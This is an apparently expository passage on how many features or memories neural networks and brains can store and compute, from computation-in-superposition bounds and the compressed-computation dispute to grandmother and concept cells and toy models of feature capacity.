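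To store a memory, the model attaches a sensory pattern to one of the scaffold's states by changing the synapses between sensory and hippocampal cells. A damaged version of the pattern later activates roughly the right hippocampal cells, the scaffold settles into the exact state, and that state recreates the original pattern. The changeable synapses hold the content of the memories, and they allow perfect recall of at most as many patterns as there are hippocampal cells, rather than exponentially many. Beyond that limit, the information recovered about each pattern falls in inverse proportion to the number stored. With 1,000 hippocampal cells, the model could store 1,000 patterns in full or 10,000 with roughly a tenth of the detail.

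The number of labels therefore grows exponentially with the number of cells, while the number of complete memories grows only in proportion to it. The large supply of labels still helps the network avoid the memory cliff, where a Hopfield network loses everything because it has stored too many patterns. The scaffold's states stay stable however many memories the network attaches to them, so the memories only become less detailed. In simulations, the model could recover a memory's exact label even when it could reconstruct the content only roughly. In MIT's *How one brain circuit encodes memories of both places and events*, Fiete, the project's senior researcher, calls the model a "first-draft model" of the brain circuit.

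## How many features a network can compute

Besides storing features, a layer usually has to compute new ones, such as a feature for red squares from the features for red and for square. Interpretability researchers call this computation in superposition if the layer computes more features than it has neurons. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for broad families of tasks, computing M features takes at least about √(M·log M) neurons and M·log M bits of parameters (weights and thresholds), ignoring constant factors. N neurons can therefore compute at most about N²/log N features. Storing M features takes far fewer neurons, only about log M if few features are active at once.

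Storing features takes fewer neurons than computing them because the neurons' activity only has to specify which k of the M features are active, which takes about k·log2(M/k) bits. To compute M new features, the weights have to specify what each one depends on, including the inactive ones. Two layers of N neurons have N² weights between them, and this number limits computation much as the number of synapses limits memory.

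### Counting functions

The simplest task in Adler and Shavit's proof is to rearrange features. Each of M outputs copies a different one of M inputs, and the parameters determine which output copies which input. There are M! possible arrangements. P bits of parameters have only 2^P settings, and each setting makes the network compute one function, so a network that can learn any arrangement needs

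P ≥ log2(M!) ≈ M·log2(M/e), where e ≈ 2.718.

Adler and Shavit present this as a message between two people. The sender picks an arrangement to stand for the message and transmits only the network's parameters. The receiver runs the network on each input and reads off the arrangement. If the parameters took fewer than log2(M!) bits, the two could compress arbitrary messages, which is impossible. The same argument works if the outputs are the ANDs of M chosen pairs of inputs, because those can also appear in M! orders.

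With 1,000 neurons and 8 bits per weight, one layer of weights holds 8 million bits, enough to specify any arrangement of about 460,000 features. With one bit per weight, the limit is about 68,000. The same 1,000 neurons can store about 300 million features in random patterns if a threshold unit reads each feature and any two features can be active at once. This follows from applying Hoeffding's inequality to the roughly M³/2 ways to choose an absent feature and an active pair, where M is the number of features. Doubling the number of neurons raises the number of features they can store to about 3 × 10^17, but the number they can compute rises less than fourfold.

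The limit on parameter bits applies to networks of any layout. The limit on neurons also assumes a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight.

Allowing errors changes the result little. Suppose the network may be wrong on a fraction ε of the inputs, with ε below 1/2. Adler and Shavit consider only arrangements that differ from each other on more than 2ε of the inputs, so that a network with this many errors still matches the intended arrangement better than any other. At least ((1 − 2ε)M)! such arrangements exist. For 460,000 features and a 10 per cent error rate, the parameters still need about 6.3 million bits, compared with 8 million when no errors are allowed.

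The proof does not rule out computing particular functions with few instructions. For example, copying every input in its original order takes almost none, however many inputs there are. If a network may produce the right set of ANDs in any order, and may make some errors, Adler and Shavit prove only that the number of bits must grow at least in proportion to M.

### A layer of ANDs, step by step

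Adler and Shavit also show how to come close to the limit. In their simplest construction, each input feature belongs to at most one AND, and at most two inputs are active. Each input has a random pattern in which a small number of neurons, proportional to log M, are on. The network adds the patterns of the active inputs and then works as follows:

1. It estimates each input's strength by averaging the activity of the neurons in that input's pattern. The estimate is about 1 for an active input and close to 0 for the rest.
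2. Every AND has its own random set of neurons, called an output channel. Both of its inputs send their estimated strengths to every neuron in the channel.
3. Each neuron subtracts 1 from its total and applies a ReLU. A total of 2 becomes 1, while totals of 1 and 0 both become 0.
4. The average activity in a channel gives the value of its AND.
5. Each AND has a new random pattern for the next layer, and the network adds these patterns in proportion to the ANDs' values.
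6. Two more rounds of ReLUs set any activity up to 1/4 to exactly 0 and any activity from 3/4 upwards to exactly 1.

The first two steps are only weighted sums, so a single N-by-N weight matrix can do both. Another matrix combines steps 4 and 5. The network therefore never needs a separate neuron for each feature.

Suppose each channel has 20 neurons, and red and square are active. All 20 neurons in the red-square channel then have activity 1, so the AND is 1. If the green-circle channel shares two of those neurons, its average is 0.1, even though neither green nor circle is active.

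One such stray value is harmless, but each neuron in the next layer receives stray values from every AND whose pattern includes that neuron. The total at each neuron grows as M·(log M)²/N². The last step can remove this total if it stays below 1/4, which requires a number of neurons proportional to √M·log M. That number exceeds the lower limit by a factor of only about √(log M).

An input that belongs to many ANDs would send activity to too many channels. For inputs in more than M^(1/4) ANDs (about 32 when M is a million), the full construction assigns each input a random set of neurons and reads an AND from the neurons that the AND's two inputs share. Allowing more inputs to be active at once requires more neurons. Allowing k active inputs multiplies the number of neurons by up to about k·2^k·log M, and for ten active inputs, k·2^k alone is more than 10,000.

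### What thresholding between layers buys

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) starts with a different task, computing the AND of every pair of M inputs. Each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs and fires when at least two of them are active. To read the AND of red and square, a linear readout averages the neurons that receive both. If red and circle are active instead, only the few of these neurons that also receive circle fire, so the average is low.

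For a fixed number of active inputs, this layer computes M(M − 1)/2 ANDs with a number of neurons that grows only as a power of log M. The layer does not violate Adler and Shavit's limit because the list of ANDs is always the same, so the weights don't have to specify it. The practical value is unclear because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the proof uses the eighth power of the logarithm, which is about 25 billion for a million inputs.

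To chain many layers, Hänni and colleagues put an error-correction layer after each layer of ANDs. This correction works if M is at most about N^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. The full network is then accurate on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs.

The table compares the formulas, with all constants set to 1 and logarithms to base 2.

| | Number of features | N = 1,000 | N = 1 million |
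|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per feature | N | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Hänni and colleagues, many layers | N^1.5, without logarithmic factors | 32,000 | 1 billion |
| Adler and Shavit's construction | N²/(log N)² | 10,000 | 2.5 billion |
| Upper limit for computing | N²/log N | 100,000 | 50 billion |
| Storing, any two active | e^(N/48), apart from a constant | 300 million | About 10^9,000 |

The N^1.5 construction looks better at 1,000 neurons only because its formula leaves out the logarithmic factors.

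Both constructions must keep interference from growing across layers. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, use a version of the Welch bound to show that linear readouts cannot avoid interference. With 32,000 features on 1,000 neurons, if each readout gives 1 for its own feature, the interference from another feature is typically 0.03 or more. If every layer doubled an error of 0.03, it would reach 0.48 after four layers, almost enough to turn a 0 into a 1. Adler and Shavit's thresholds return every activity to exactly 0 or 1 after each stage, so the error never accumulates and the network can have any number of layers.

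Borobia and colleagues also attribute the difference between N^1.5 and nearly N² features to this thresholding. Shi and colleagues are more cautious, since any linear readout with an error below 1/2 becomes exact after a threshold. The two constructions also perform different tasks and route their inputs differently, and Hänni and colleagues' correction layers already round the activity, with a small error left over. Thresholding makes deep computation possible, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the extra features.

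### Reading every AND from one stored vector

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, calculate how many neurons it takes to store M features so that threshold units can read the AND of every pair. Each feature has a random pattern across the N neurons, which hold the sum of the k active features' patterns. Each of the M(M − 1)/2 ANDs has its own threshold unit, which does not count towards N. The unit's weights are the sum of its two features' patterns, so its weighted sum is about 2 if both features are active, 1 if one is, and 0 if neither is.

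The answer depends on where the threshold lies and on what counts as success. The threshold can be at the midpoint, 1.5, or at the best possible value. Success can mean that the expected number of wrong outputs approaches zero, or that all the outputs are correct with a probability approaching 1. When M is vastly larger than k, the required number of neurons is 16, 8, 4 or 2 times k·log M, with natural logarithms. The last column gives rough figures for ten active features out of a million, from Li and colleagues' fuller formulas:

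| Threshold | Requirement | Neurons when M is vastly larger than k | k = 10, M = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | Expected number of errors near zero | 16k·log M | 2,580 |
| Midpoint | All outputs almost certainly correct | 8k·log M | 2,190 |
| Best | Expected number of errors near zero | 4k·log M | 1,520 |
| Best | All outputs almost certainly correct | 2k·log M | 1,370 |

For a million features, the strictest setting needs only about twice as many neurons as the most lenient. The ratio reaches eight only when log M is much larger than log k.

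The best threshold is above 1.5. Far more pairs have one active feature than two, so the largest accidental overlap is larger among pairs with one active feature, and they need a wider margin below the threshold.

Requiring every output to be correct is different from limiting the expected number of errors, because many outputs share the same features. If one absent feature happens to overlap strongly with the stored vector, its ANDs with many of the active features can all be wrong at once. This is a single failure under the first definition, but it adds many errors to the expected number. A few cases with many errors can therefore keep the expected number high even when errors almost never occur.

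Simulations confirmed both effects. With 1,024 active features out of about 10^12 and about 370,000 neurons, Li and colleagues ran 4,096 trials for each threshold. All the outputs were correct in 3,984 trials with a threshold chosen for that purpose, in 3,912 with the threshold that minimises expected errors, and in only 2 with the midpoint. In another simulation, with 1,024^64 features and the midpoint threshold, all 4,096 trials were free of errors, although the expected number of errors per trial was about 2.8 × 10^19. (The simulations could handle so many features because they sampled only the most extreme overlaps.)

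Thresholding the individual features before combining them further reduces the number of neurons needed. If M = k⁴, reading each feature with its own threshold unit takes about 18k·log k neurons, while reading the ANDs directly takes about 50k·log k. Once the features are thresholded, computing the ANDs is exact, but this method requires an extra layer with one unit for every feature.

All these figures apply to random sets of active features. If the outputs have to be correct for every possible set, N must again grow as k²·log M. Passing the ANDs on to another layer also takes more neurons, because ten active features produce 45 active ANDs.

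### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Elhage and colleagues gave an early example in which a small network learned to output the absolute values of more features than it had hidden neurons. Computing each absolute value separately takes two ReLU neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The network had too few neurons for that, so the features had to share them.

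A later example from Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) started a dispute. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, they trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs, most of which were zero at any time. A separate path carried the inputs directly to the output, so the neurons only had to supply the ReLUs. A network without superposition could compute 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignore the others, giving an average squared error of about 0.083 per active feature. The trained network had a lower error, which suggested that it was computing more ReLUs than it had neurons. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" and suspected that it might differ from computation in superposition.

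Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the direct path. This path carried the 100 inputs as random patterns across 1,000 dimensions. The patterns overlapped slightly (typically by about 0.03), so a little of each input leaked into the other outputs, and the neurons also had to correct these leaks.

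When Bhagat and colleagues removed the leaks, the network no longer beat the simple solution. A network trained with leaks also lost its advantage as soon as training continued without them. The advantage grew with the size of the leaks, up to about 0.03. The neurons' weights lay mostly along the 50 directions in which correcting the leaks mattered most. The explanation is incomplete, because weights the researchers built from the leaks alone beat the simple solution but did not match the trained network. Even so, there is strong evidence that the original network's low error did not come from computing 100 ReLUs.

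Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the direct path. The network still learned only half of the 100 features when training penalised squared errors, but it learned all 100 about equally well when training penalised the fourth power of the errors.

The power to which the loss raises each error can determine whether a network shares neurons among features. Suppose a network can either compute 50 features perfectly and miss another 50 by 1 each, or miss all 100 by 0.75 each. The squared errors total 50 in the first case and about 56 in the second, so training on squared error favours ignoring half the features. The fourth powers of the errors total 50 and about 32, so training on those favours sharing neurons among all 100 features.

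In the new network, each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activity that one feature produced to another feature's neurons. In every pair they tested, the network's largest output then belonged to the second feature. They also built networks from hand-designed codes of this kind, using just three adjustable numbers. The best had an error 12 per cent larger than the trained network's, while the simple solution's error was 28 times as large.

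This is good evidence that the 50 neurons compute 100 functions, though only approximately, because the outputs are systematically too small. Stefan Heimersheim co-wrote all three papers, so the dispute is partly one researcher revising earlier work.

Borobia and colleagues provide independent evidence from 400 small networks. For networks with twice as many features as neurons, they calculated how many features could be active at once before threshold units could no longer detect every feature reliably. After training with squared errors, detection failed for some feature as soon as two were active. After training with fourth powers of the errors, every feature remained detectable with up to 4 active on 50 neurons and up to 10 on 400 neurons. The limits for untrained random patterns were 3 and 8, so training with fourth powers improved on chance only modestly.

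Features also share neurons in other trained networks. Adler and Shavit report that later work with Dan Alistarh found output channels like theirs in small networks trained on ANDs. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) found dense circuits in networks trained to compute the AND of every pair of inputs.

However, finding an AND in a network's activity does not show that the network learned to compute it. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes every pairwise AND readable by a weighted sum. The transplant experiment is stronger evidence because it changed what the network did.

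## What recordings from brains show

According to Rolls (2017) in *Computational Neuroscience*, Jerry Lettvin coined the term "grandmother cell" in about 1969 for a neuron that fires only when a person sees their grandmother. In 1972 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow speculated that one or a few such cells might represent each familiar object or face, which would be a local code. Most neuroscientists reject the idea, partly because they think such a code would need too many neurons.

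### The capacity argument against grandmother cells

The argument has two premises. A local code needs at least one neuron for each thing it represents, and a brain has to represent more things than it has neurons. The first premise is true by definition, but whether the second is true depends on what the brain has to represent.

Collins and Jin's *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* distinguishes between how the brain describes what it is looking at and how it recognizes something familiar. The description has to work for any possible stimulus, including faces the person has never seen. No brain could give every possible stimulus its own neuron, so this stage needs a distributed code. Recognition only has to signal which familiar thing is present, if any. Someone who learned a new concept every second for 80 years would know 2.5 billion concepts, or one for every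 40 of the brain's about 10^11 neurons.

A local code for familiar things need not waste neurons, because storing what a person knows about each thing already takes many synapses. Collins and Jin estimate that a synapse holds about one bit, allowing for redundancy. If someone has 5,000 memories of 10,000 bits each, storing them takes 50 million synapses. At 10,000 synapses per neuron, that is 5,000 neurons, or one per memory, whichever code the brain uses. The 10,000 bits is an assumption, and if each memory took only 1,000 bits, 500 neurons would have enough synapses. A local code would then use ten times as many neurons as necessary, but 5,000 is still a tiny fraction of the neurons in a brain.

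Collins and Jin also compare two memory models that have 1,000 input neurons and about a million synapses each. In Hopfield's distributed model, each memory is a list of 50 properties of a person, and recall deteriorates at about 250 memories. The other model, by Baum, Moody and Wilczek, adds one neuron for each memory. With 500 extra neurons, it stores 500 memories and completes partial descriptions just as well.

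Capacity therefore rules out a brain that uses only local codes, but not a layer of grandmother cells that receives input from a distributed code. Defenders of grandmother cells have usually had something like the latter in mind.

### Face cells in monkeys

*The representational capacity of the distributed encoding of information* (1997) measured how many faces a small group of neurons can tell apart. Rolls, Treves and Tovee recorded 14 neurons in the temporal cortex of one macaque while it looked at 20 human and monkey faces, one at a time. All 14 were face-selective, meaning that each responded more than twice as strongly to its best face as to its best non-face picture. The monkey saw each face at least ten times, and they counted the spikes that each neuron fired over half a second. They used nine trials to learn the average response to each face, then tried to identify the face from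 the response in the remaining trial.

Decoding the responses of one neuron identified the face correctly 14 per cent of the time on average, compared with 5 per cent by chance, and decoding all 14 together did so 67 per cent of the time. The information about which face the monkey was seeing rose almost linearly, from 0.33 bits for one neuron to 2.77 bits for 14. Since b bits are enough to tell 2^b equally likely faces apart, linear growth in information means exponential growth in the number of faces the neurons can distinguish. Abbott, Rolls and Tovee (1996) had reached the same conclusion in *Representational Capacity of Face Coding in Monkeys* by combining recordings with simulations.

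The line bends slightly as neurons are added because 20 faces require only log2(20) = 4.32 bits, which limits how much there is to learn. Suppose that each neuron on its own leaves a share Φ of this information missing, and that the neurons' contributions overlap at random. N neurons then provide

4.32·(1 − Φ^N) bits.

A single neuron provides 0.33 bits, so Φ is about 0.92. The formula then predicts 2.9 bits for 14 neurons, close to the measured 2.77. *Representational capacity of a set of independent neurons* (Samengo and Treves, 2002) derives the same general shape, a linear rise followed by saturation, for any neurons that respond independently.

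If each neuron kept adding 0.33 bits as the set of faces grew, 100 neurons would carry 33 bits, enough to distinguish almost 10 billion faces. This extrapolates far beyond the data. The 14 neurons carried 2.77 bits, enough to tell about seven faces apart perfectly, which is fewer than the 14 faces that 14 noiseless grandmother cells could represent.

Linear growth is also weaker evidence against a local code than it seems. Rolls and colleagues expect the information in a local code to grow only logarithmically, which is correct if the number of faces grows along with the number of neurons. But their set of faces was fixed. If N noiseless grandmother cells each responded to a different one of the 20 faces, they would provide

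log2(20) − ((20 − N)/20)·log2(20 − N) bits.

One grandmother cell would provide 0.29 bits, seven would provide 1.92 and 14 would provide 3.55, so the information would also rise almost linearly with the number of cells. A larger set of faces would distinguish the two codes. The same 14 grandmother cells would provide only 0.16 bits about a set of 1,000 faces, because they would rarely fire.

The responses of individual neurons are better evidence. Rolls measures how widely a neuron responds by squaring its average firing rate and dividing by the average of its squared rates. This measure is 1 for a neuron that responds equally to everything, and 1/68, or about 0.015, for a neuron that fires for only one of 68 pictures. The 14 neurons averaged 0.65 on the 68 pictures, or 0.33 after subtracting the rate at which they fired without any picture, and none came close to 0.015. One typical neuron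 carried 2.2 bits of information about its best face, 2.0 and 1.5 bits about the next two, and less about the others. These were clearly not grandmother cells for the faces in the experiment. However, at least ten times as many neurons in the same area did not respond to any of the pictures, and some of those could be very selective.

Other neurons could read this distributed code easily. One decoder used a normalised weighted sum to compare the firing rates with the average pattern for each face, then chose the best match. It was right 66 per cent of the time, almost as often as the near-optimal method. Even a 50-millisecond window provided 1.49 bits. Rolls and colleagues did not record the 14 neurons simultaneously, so they could not have detected noise that affects many neurons at once and does not average out. Rolls reports that later simultaneous recordings showed the same linear growth,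 although again with small groups of neurons.

### Concept cells in humans

Before some epilepsy surgery, surgeons implant electrodes in the patient's brain to find where the seizures begin. The electrodes can also record single neurons, often in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported neurons there that responded to particular people, objects or scenes. The best known responded to photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston, and Vankov and Bowers cite it as a striking example of selectivity.

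Researchers now call these neurons concept cells. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026) defines them as neurons that respond to different pictures of the same person or object, and to the written and spoken name. A photograph and a spoken name share no sensory features, so the cell must respond to what they mean.

A concept cell can still respond to more than one concept. Stephen Waydo and colleagues estimated in 2006 that neurons in the medial temporal lobe respond to between 0.2 and 1 per cent of stimuli. According to Plaut and McClelland, Quian Quiroga's group used such figures to estimate that each neuron responds to 50 to 150 of 10,000 to 30,000 familiar objects, or about 0.5 per cent. If a familiar object activates two in every thousand of the roughly one billion neurons there, about two million neurons respond to it.

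The large number of neurons per concept also explains how researchers found an Aniston neuron. If there were only one among a billion neurons, a study that recorded 1,000 of them would have had a one-in-a-million chance of including it.

### Why a selective neuron does not prove a local code

Experimenters can show a patient only a small fraction of the things the patient knows. Suppose someone knows 20,000 concepts and sees pictures of 100 of them, chosen at random. The chances of each outcome for a grandmother cell and for a neuron that responds to 100 concepts are:

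| Concepts that activate the neuron | Responds to no picture | Responds to one | Responds to two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 100 | 61% | 30% | 9% |

When the second kind of neuron responds at all, it responds to only one picture about 77 per cent of the time, and so looks like a grandmother cell. If an experimenter records 950 real grandmother cells and 50 neurons of the second kind, about 20 of the 1,000 neurons will respond to exactly one picture, but only about five of those will be grandmother cells. Nearly all the other grandmother cells will stay silent. The experimenter can therefore mistake ordinary neurons for grandmother cells and miss most of the real ones.

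Plaut and McClelland raised this problem in response to Bowers, who had argued in 2009 that highly selective neurons are consistent with local codes. One of their examples is a 1992 study of monkeys by Young and Yamane, in which one neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. A defender of local codes can say that the other 849 neurons represent faces that were not in the experiment, but the selective neuron might also have responded to some of those faces, or to a feature that only one of the 27 faces happened to have. To prove that a neuron responds to only one thing, researchers would have to test it on every possible stimulus.

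Bowers also suggested that the 50 to 150 objects estimated to activate a neuron might all be stimuli of the same person. Plaut and McClelland replied that Waydo and colleagues estimated the share of distinct stimuli that activate a neuron. If each neuron responded to only one of M people or objects, this share would be 1/M. A share of at least 0.2 per cent would then mean that M was at most 500, and people can recognise far more than 500 things.

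This reply is sound if all the neurons are about equally selective, as Waydo and colleagues assumed. Collins and Jin drop this assumption. If a neuron responds to a share α of all concepts, the chance that it responds to exactly n of p test pictures is

(p choose n)·α^n·(1 − α)^(p − n).

Neurons with different values of α produce a mixture of these distributions, so counting how many neurons respond to no picture, one picture, two pictures and so on can reveal whether there is more than one kind of neuron. When Collins and Jin applied this method to the human data from 2005, they found two groups. Fewer than about 5 per cent of the neurons responded fairly often and the rest responded much more rarely, a difference that a single average for all the neurons hides.

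They conclude that the second group could distinguish 100,000 categories or more, enough for real grandmother cells. This number depends heavily on unreported neurons. There may be 30 silent neurons near the electrodes for each one in the data, and counting them all as extremely selective makes the average neuron look about 30 times as selective. But some may be silent for other reasons. The analysis shows that the recordings are compatible with grandmother cells, but not that the cells exist.

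Even a neuron that responds to only one thing is easy to misinterpret. Collins and Jin point out that a neuron that in an experiment responds to only one person might represent an episode involving that person. It would then also respond to other parts of the episode, which the experimenter has no reason to test.

Quian Quiroga and Gabriel Kreiman also replied to Bowers in 2010. They argued that local and distributed codes lie on a continuum and are hard to tell apart in real data, so researchers should measure how sparse the responses are instead of choosing between labels. They also thought that different brain areas might use different codes. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) keeps to this view. It describes concept cells as building blocks for memories of events, and contrasts them with the more distributed codes that the neocortex uses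 for general knowledge.

### Human recordings from 2025 and 2026

Most early studies used pictures chosen in advance, so they could not explore what else a responsive neuron might respond to. *Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2025) describes an experiment in which a program analysed the spikes while the patient was still watching. Whenever a picture produced a response, the program chose further pictures according to how similar they were to it in meaning. Concept cells had tuning curves in which the response changed gradually with meaning rather than being all-or-none. The curves were steepest in the hippocampus. A continuous space of meanings fitted the activity of the whole population better than a set of categories did.

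Graded responses make it harder to say how many concepts a neuron represents. A neuron with a smooth tuning curve counts as responding to more concepts when the experimenter sets a lower threshold, so estimates such as 50 to 150 partly depend on the threshold. Tuning curves also do not settle the dispute over definitions, because they fit both Page's version of a local code, which allows weaker responses to similar things, and coarse coding, in which neighbouring concepts share neurons.

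Recordings made during speech suggest a more distributed code. Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus*, recorded hundreds of hippocampal neurons while patients listened to speech. The joint activity of many neurons represented a word's meaning, and each of these neurons responded to words from several unrelated categories. Concept cells are found in the same region. However, viewing separate pictures and following a story are different tasks, and neither experiment tested whether the same neurons behave differently in each.

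Outside the medial temporal lobe, researchers have found more specialisation by type of information than by individual concept. NIH's *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech* (2026) describes recordings from the frontotemporal cortex of eight patients during ordinary conversation. The recordings covered 579 neurons and nearly 2,000 sentences, according to Ji Jingjie's *大脑如何构建句子？* ("How does the brain build sentences?", 2026). About 9.2 per cent of the neurons were tuned to parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Most neurons that responded to language responded mainly to either sentence structure or word meaning, and very few handled both. A neuron tuned to nouns is selective, but it helps represent thousands of words, so the code for words is still distributed by the 1986 definitions.

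Context has different effects on word neurons and concept cells. In *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* (2024), neurons became less selective for word meaning when patients heard the same words in random order. In one group of nine neurons, an index of selectivity fell from 0.34 to 0.19. Katlowitz, Belanger and colleagues found in *Linguistic contextualization in the human hippocampus* (2026) that the response to a word also reflects the words before it. An earlier version of their work, *Attention is all you need (in the brain)*, describes the response as a weighted sum of the word's own pattern and the patterns of its context words. If so, the hippocampus uses linear superposition, and words can interfere with one another there. The interference could be small if only a few nearby words have much weight.

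The responses of concept cells hardly changed with context. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (2025), patients learned two stories about the same person or place. During learning, 97 per cent of the neurons that responded to the person or place responded in the same way to both stories, and during recall all of them did. Fewer than 1 per cent of the other neurons responded to a particular person or place in only one of the stories. *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* also reports that largely separate neurons responded to pictures and to the questions patients had to answer about them. Only 50 neurons responded to specific combinations of picture and question.

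Representing 1,000 people in 1,000 situations would take a million neurons if each combination had its own neuron, but only 2,000 if one group had a neuron for each person and another had a neuron for each situation. Thorpe's semi-local code reduces the number of neurons in the same way and raises the same binding problem, because something has to record which person was in which situation. The second study proposes that the two groups reactivate each other during recall, which would put this record in the connections between them.

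### Counting and detection

Capacity is only one constraint on a neural code. In *The Limits of Counting Accuracy in Distributed Neural Representations*, Gardner-Medwin and Barlow (2001) point out that an animal needs some way of counting events to learn that two of them are connected, because it has to compare how often they occur together with how often they would do so by chance.

A simple model shows why distributed codes make counting hard. Let each event activate its own small random set of the N neurons, and let each neuron keep a tally of how often it has been active. To estimate how often an event has occurred, average the tallies of its neurons and subtract the amount that other events would contribute on average. If M other events have each occurred n times, the remaining error is typically about

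n·√(M/N).

With 1,000 neurons, the error is a tenth of n when there are ten other events and as large as n when there are 1,000. These errors arise even though the events happened one at a time, because every event that has ever occurred adds to the tallies. A local code would count each event exactly.

Gardner-Medwin and Barlow likewise conclude that a distributed code can count many fewer events than it can represent. They add that rare but important events should activate more neurons than common or unimportant ones. In the simple model, this helps because averaging over more tallies reduces the error, and common events that activate few neurons disturb fewer tallies. An advantage of distributed codes is that they can count unforeseen events, for which no neuron could have been set aside.

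Local codes also help with detection. Barlow and Gardner-Medwin (2000), in *Localist representation can improve efficiency for detection and counting*, argue that neurons dedicated to a feature can detect it very efficiently in noisy data, and that a distributed code needs more neurons to do equally well. Brains are noisy, so it makes sense for them to dedicate neurons to the events that matter most to behaviour, which could explain some very selective neurons even where capacity is plentiful.

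### Energy and mixed selectivity

Spikes use energy, which favours codes with few active neurons. An on/off neuron that is active half the time carries at most one bit, while one that is active 1 per cent of the time carries at most 0.08 bits. To carry 100 bits, a dense code needs at least 100 neurons, with about 50 active at a time. A sparse code with 1 per cent of its neurons active needs at least 1,240 or so, but only about 12 are active at a time. The sparse code saves energy if the reduction in spikes saves more energy than it takes to keep the extra neurons alive. This saving is a reason for sparse codes in general, of which grandmother cells are the extreme case.

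Ease of readout can favour neurons that respond to combinations of features, a property called mixed selectivity. Thorpe's black circles and white triangles, which no threshold unit can pick out from separate colour and shape neurons, show the benefit. Let x be 1 for black and 0 for white, and let y be 1 for a circle and 0 for a triangle. Add a neuron z that is active only for black circles, and the sum

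2z − x − y

is 0 for black circles and white triangles and −1 for the other two items, so a threshold of −1/2 separates them. A neuron that responded to x + y would be no help, because a downstream unit can already compute that sum for itself. The mixture has to be nonlinear.

In 2013, Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues argued from recordings in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that nonlinear mixed selectivity lets downstream neurons learn many more responses from the same population. In the extreme case, every combination would have its own neuron, as in Thorpe's local code, and there would be no automatic generalisation.

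The human medial temporal lobe seems to make little use of such neurons to represent combinations of people and situations, since both studies of context found very few. The hippocampal neurons that respond to unrelated kinds of words are not clear examples either, because they may simply add their responses to each category, which would not make any new combination of the categories easier to decode.

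## Measuring feature capacity in trained networks

Neuroscientists can record only a tiny sample of a brain's neurons, but researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network, on any input they like. They still cannot count the network's features directly, because nobody knows in advance what the features are. Most attempts to estimate the number start from the superposition hypothesis, the idea that networks commonly represent more features than they have neurons. Elhage and colleagues describe such a network as a noisy simulation of a larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. In 2022 they tested the idea on toy models, which are small, simplified networks whose features they could choose themselves.

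### The toy models

A toy model squeezes the strengths of M features through N neurons and then tries to reconstruct them. Each strength is zero with a set probability, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. If x is the list of strengths and w_i is the pattern of feature i, the neurons' activity is h = Wx, where the patterns are the columns of W. The network's output is

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

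and training adjusts W and the biases b to reduce the squared errors, each multiplied by the importance of its feature. Elhage and colleagues varied the importance of the features and how often they were zero.

In one experiment, a network with two neurons was trained to store five features of decreasing importance. When the features were almost always active, the network gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon. Networks without the final ReLU kept only the N most important features, each in its own dimension, however sparse the features were.

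The ReLU makes sharing worthwhile because it removes negative interference, as it did for the three colours on two neurons. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference, but it shrinks the readouts of active features.

The switch from separate to shared dimensions can be abrupt. Suppose that two features compete for one neuron, that each is active with probability q, and that the second has importance I, compared with 1 for the first. If the network drops the second feature and always guesses its average, the expected loss is I·(q/3 − q²/4). If it gives the two features opposite directions, both readouts are wrong by the smaller of the two strengths whenever both features are active, and the expected loss is (1 + I)·q²/6. For I up to 1, sharing is therefore better when

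q < 4I/(2 + 5I).

Two equally important features should share the neuron if they are active less than 57 per cent of the time. If the second feature is only a tenth as important, sharing is better only below 16 per cent. At the boundary, the best arrangement switches abruptly from one solution to the other. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each combination of sparsity and importance and also found sharp boundaries.

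### Capacity as a shared budget

To measure how much of a dimension each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues defined a quantity they call feature dimensionality. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call the same quantity capacity:

C_i = |w_i|⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)².

The sum in the denominator includes the feature's overlap with itself, so a feature at right angles to all the others has capacity 1. A feature that overlaps with only one other, of the same length and pointing in the opposite direction, has capacity 1/2. A feature that the network has dropped has capacity 0.

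The capacities of all the features add up to at most N. To see why, imagine that the features are independent and that each has a variance of 1. Read each feature by using its own pattern as the weights. Scherlis and colleagues show that C_i is then the squared correlation between the feature and its readout, so a suitably rescaled readout explains a share C_i of the feature's variance. The M readouts together leave M − (C_1 + … + C_M) of the variance unexplained. But linear readouts from N neurons always leave at least M − N unexplained, so

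C_1 + C_2 + … + C_M ≤ N.

Capacity depends only on the patterns, so this holds even if the real features are not independent. (Scherlis and colleagues prove it directly from the geometry of the patterns.)

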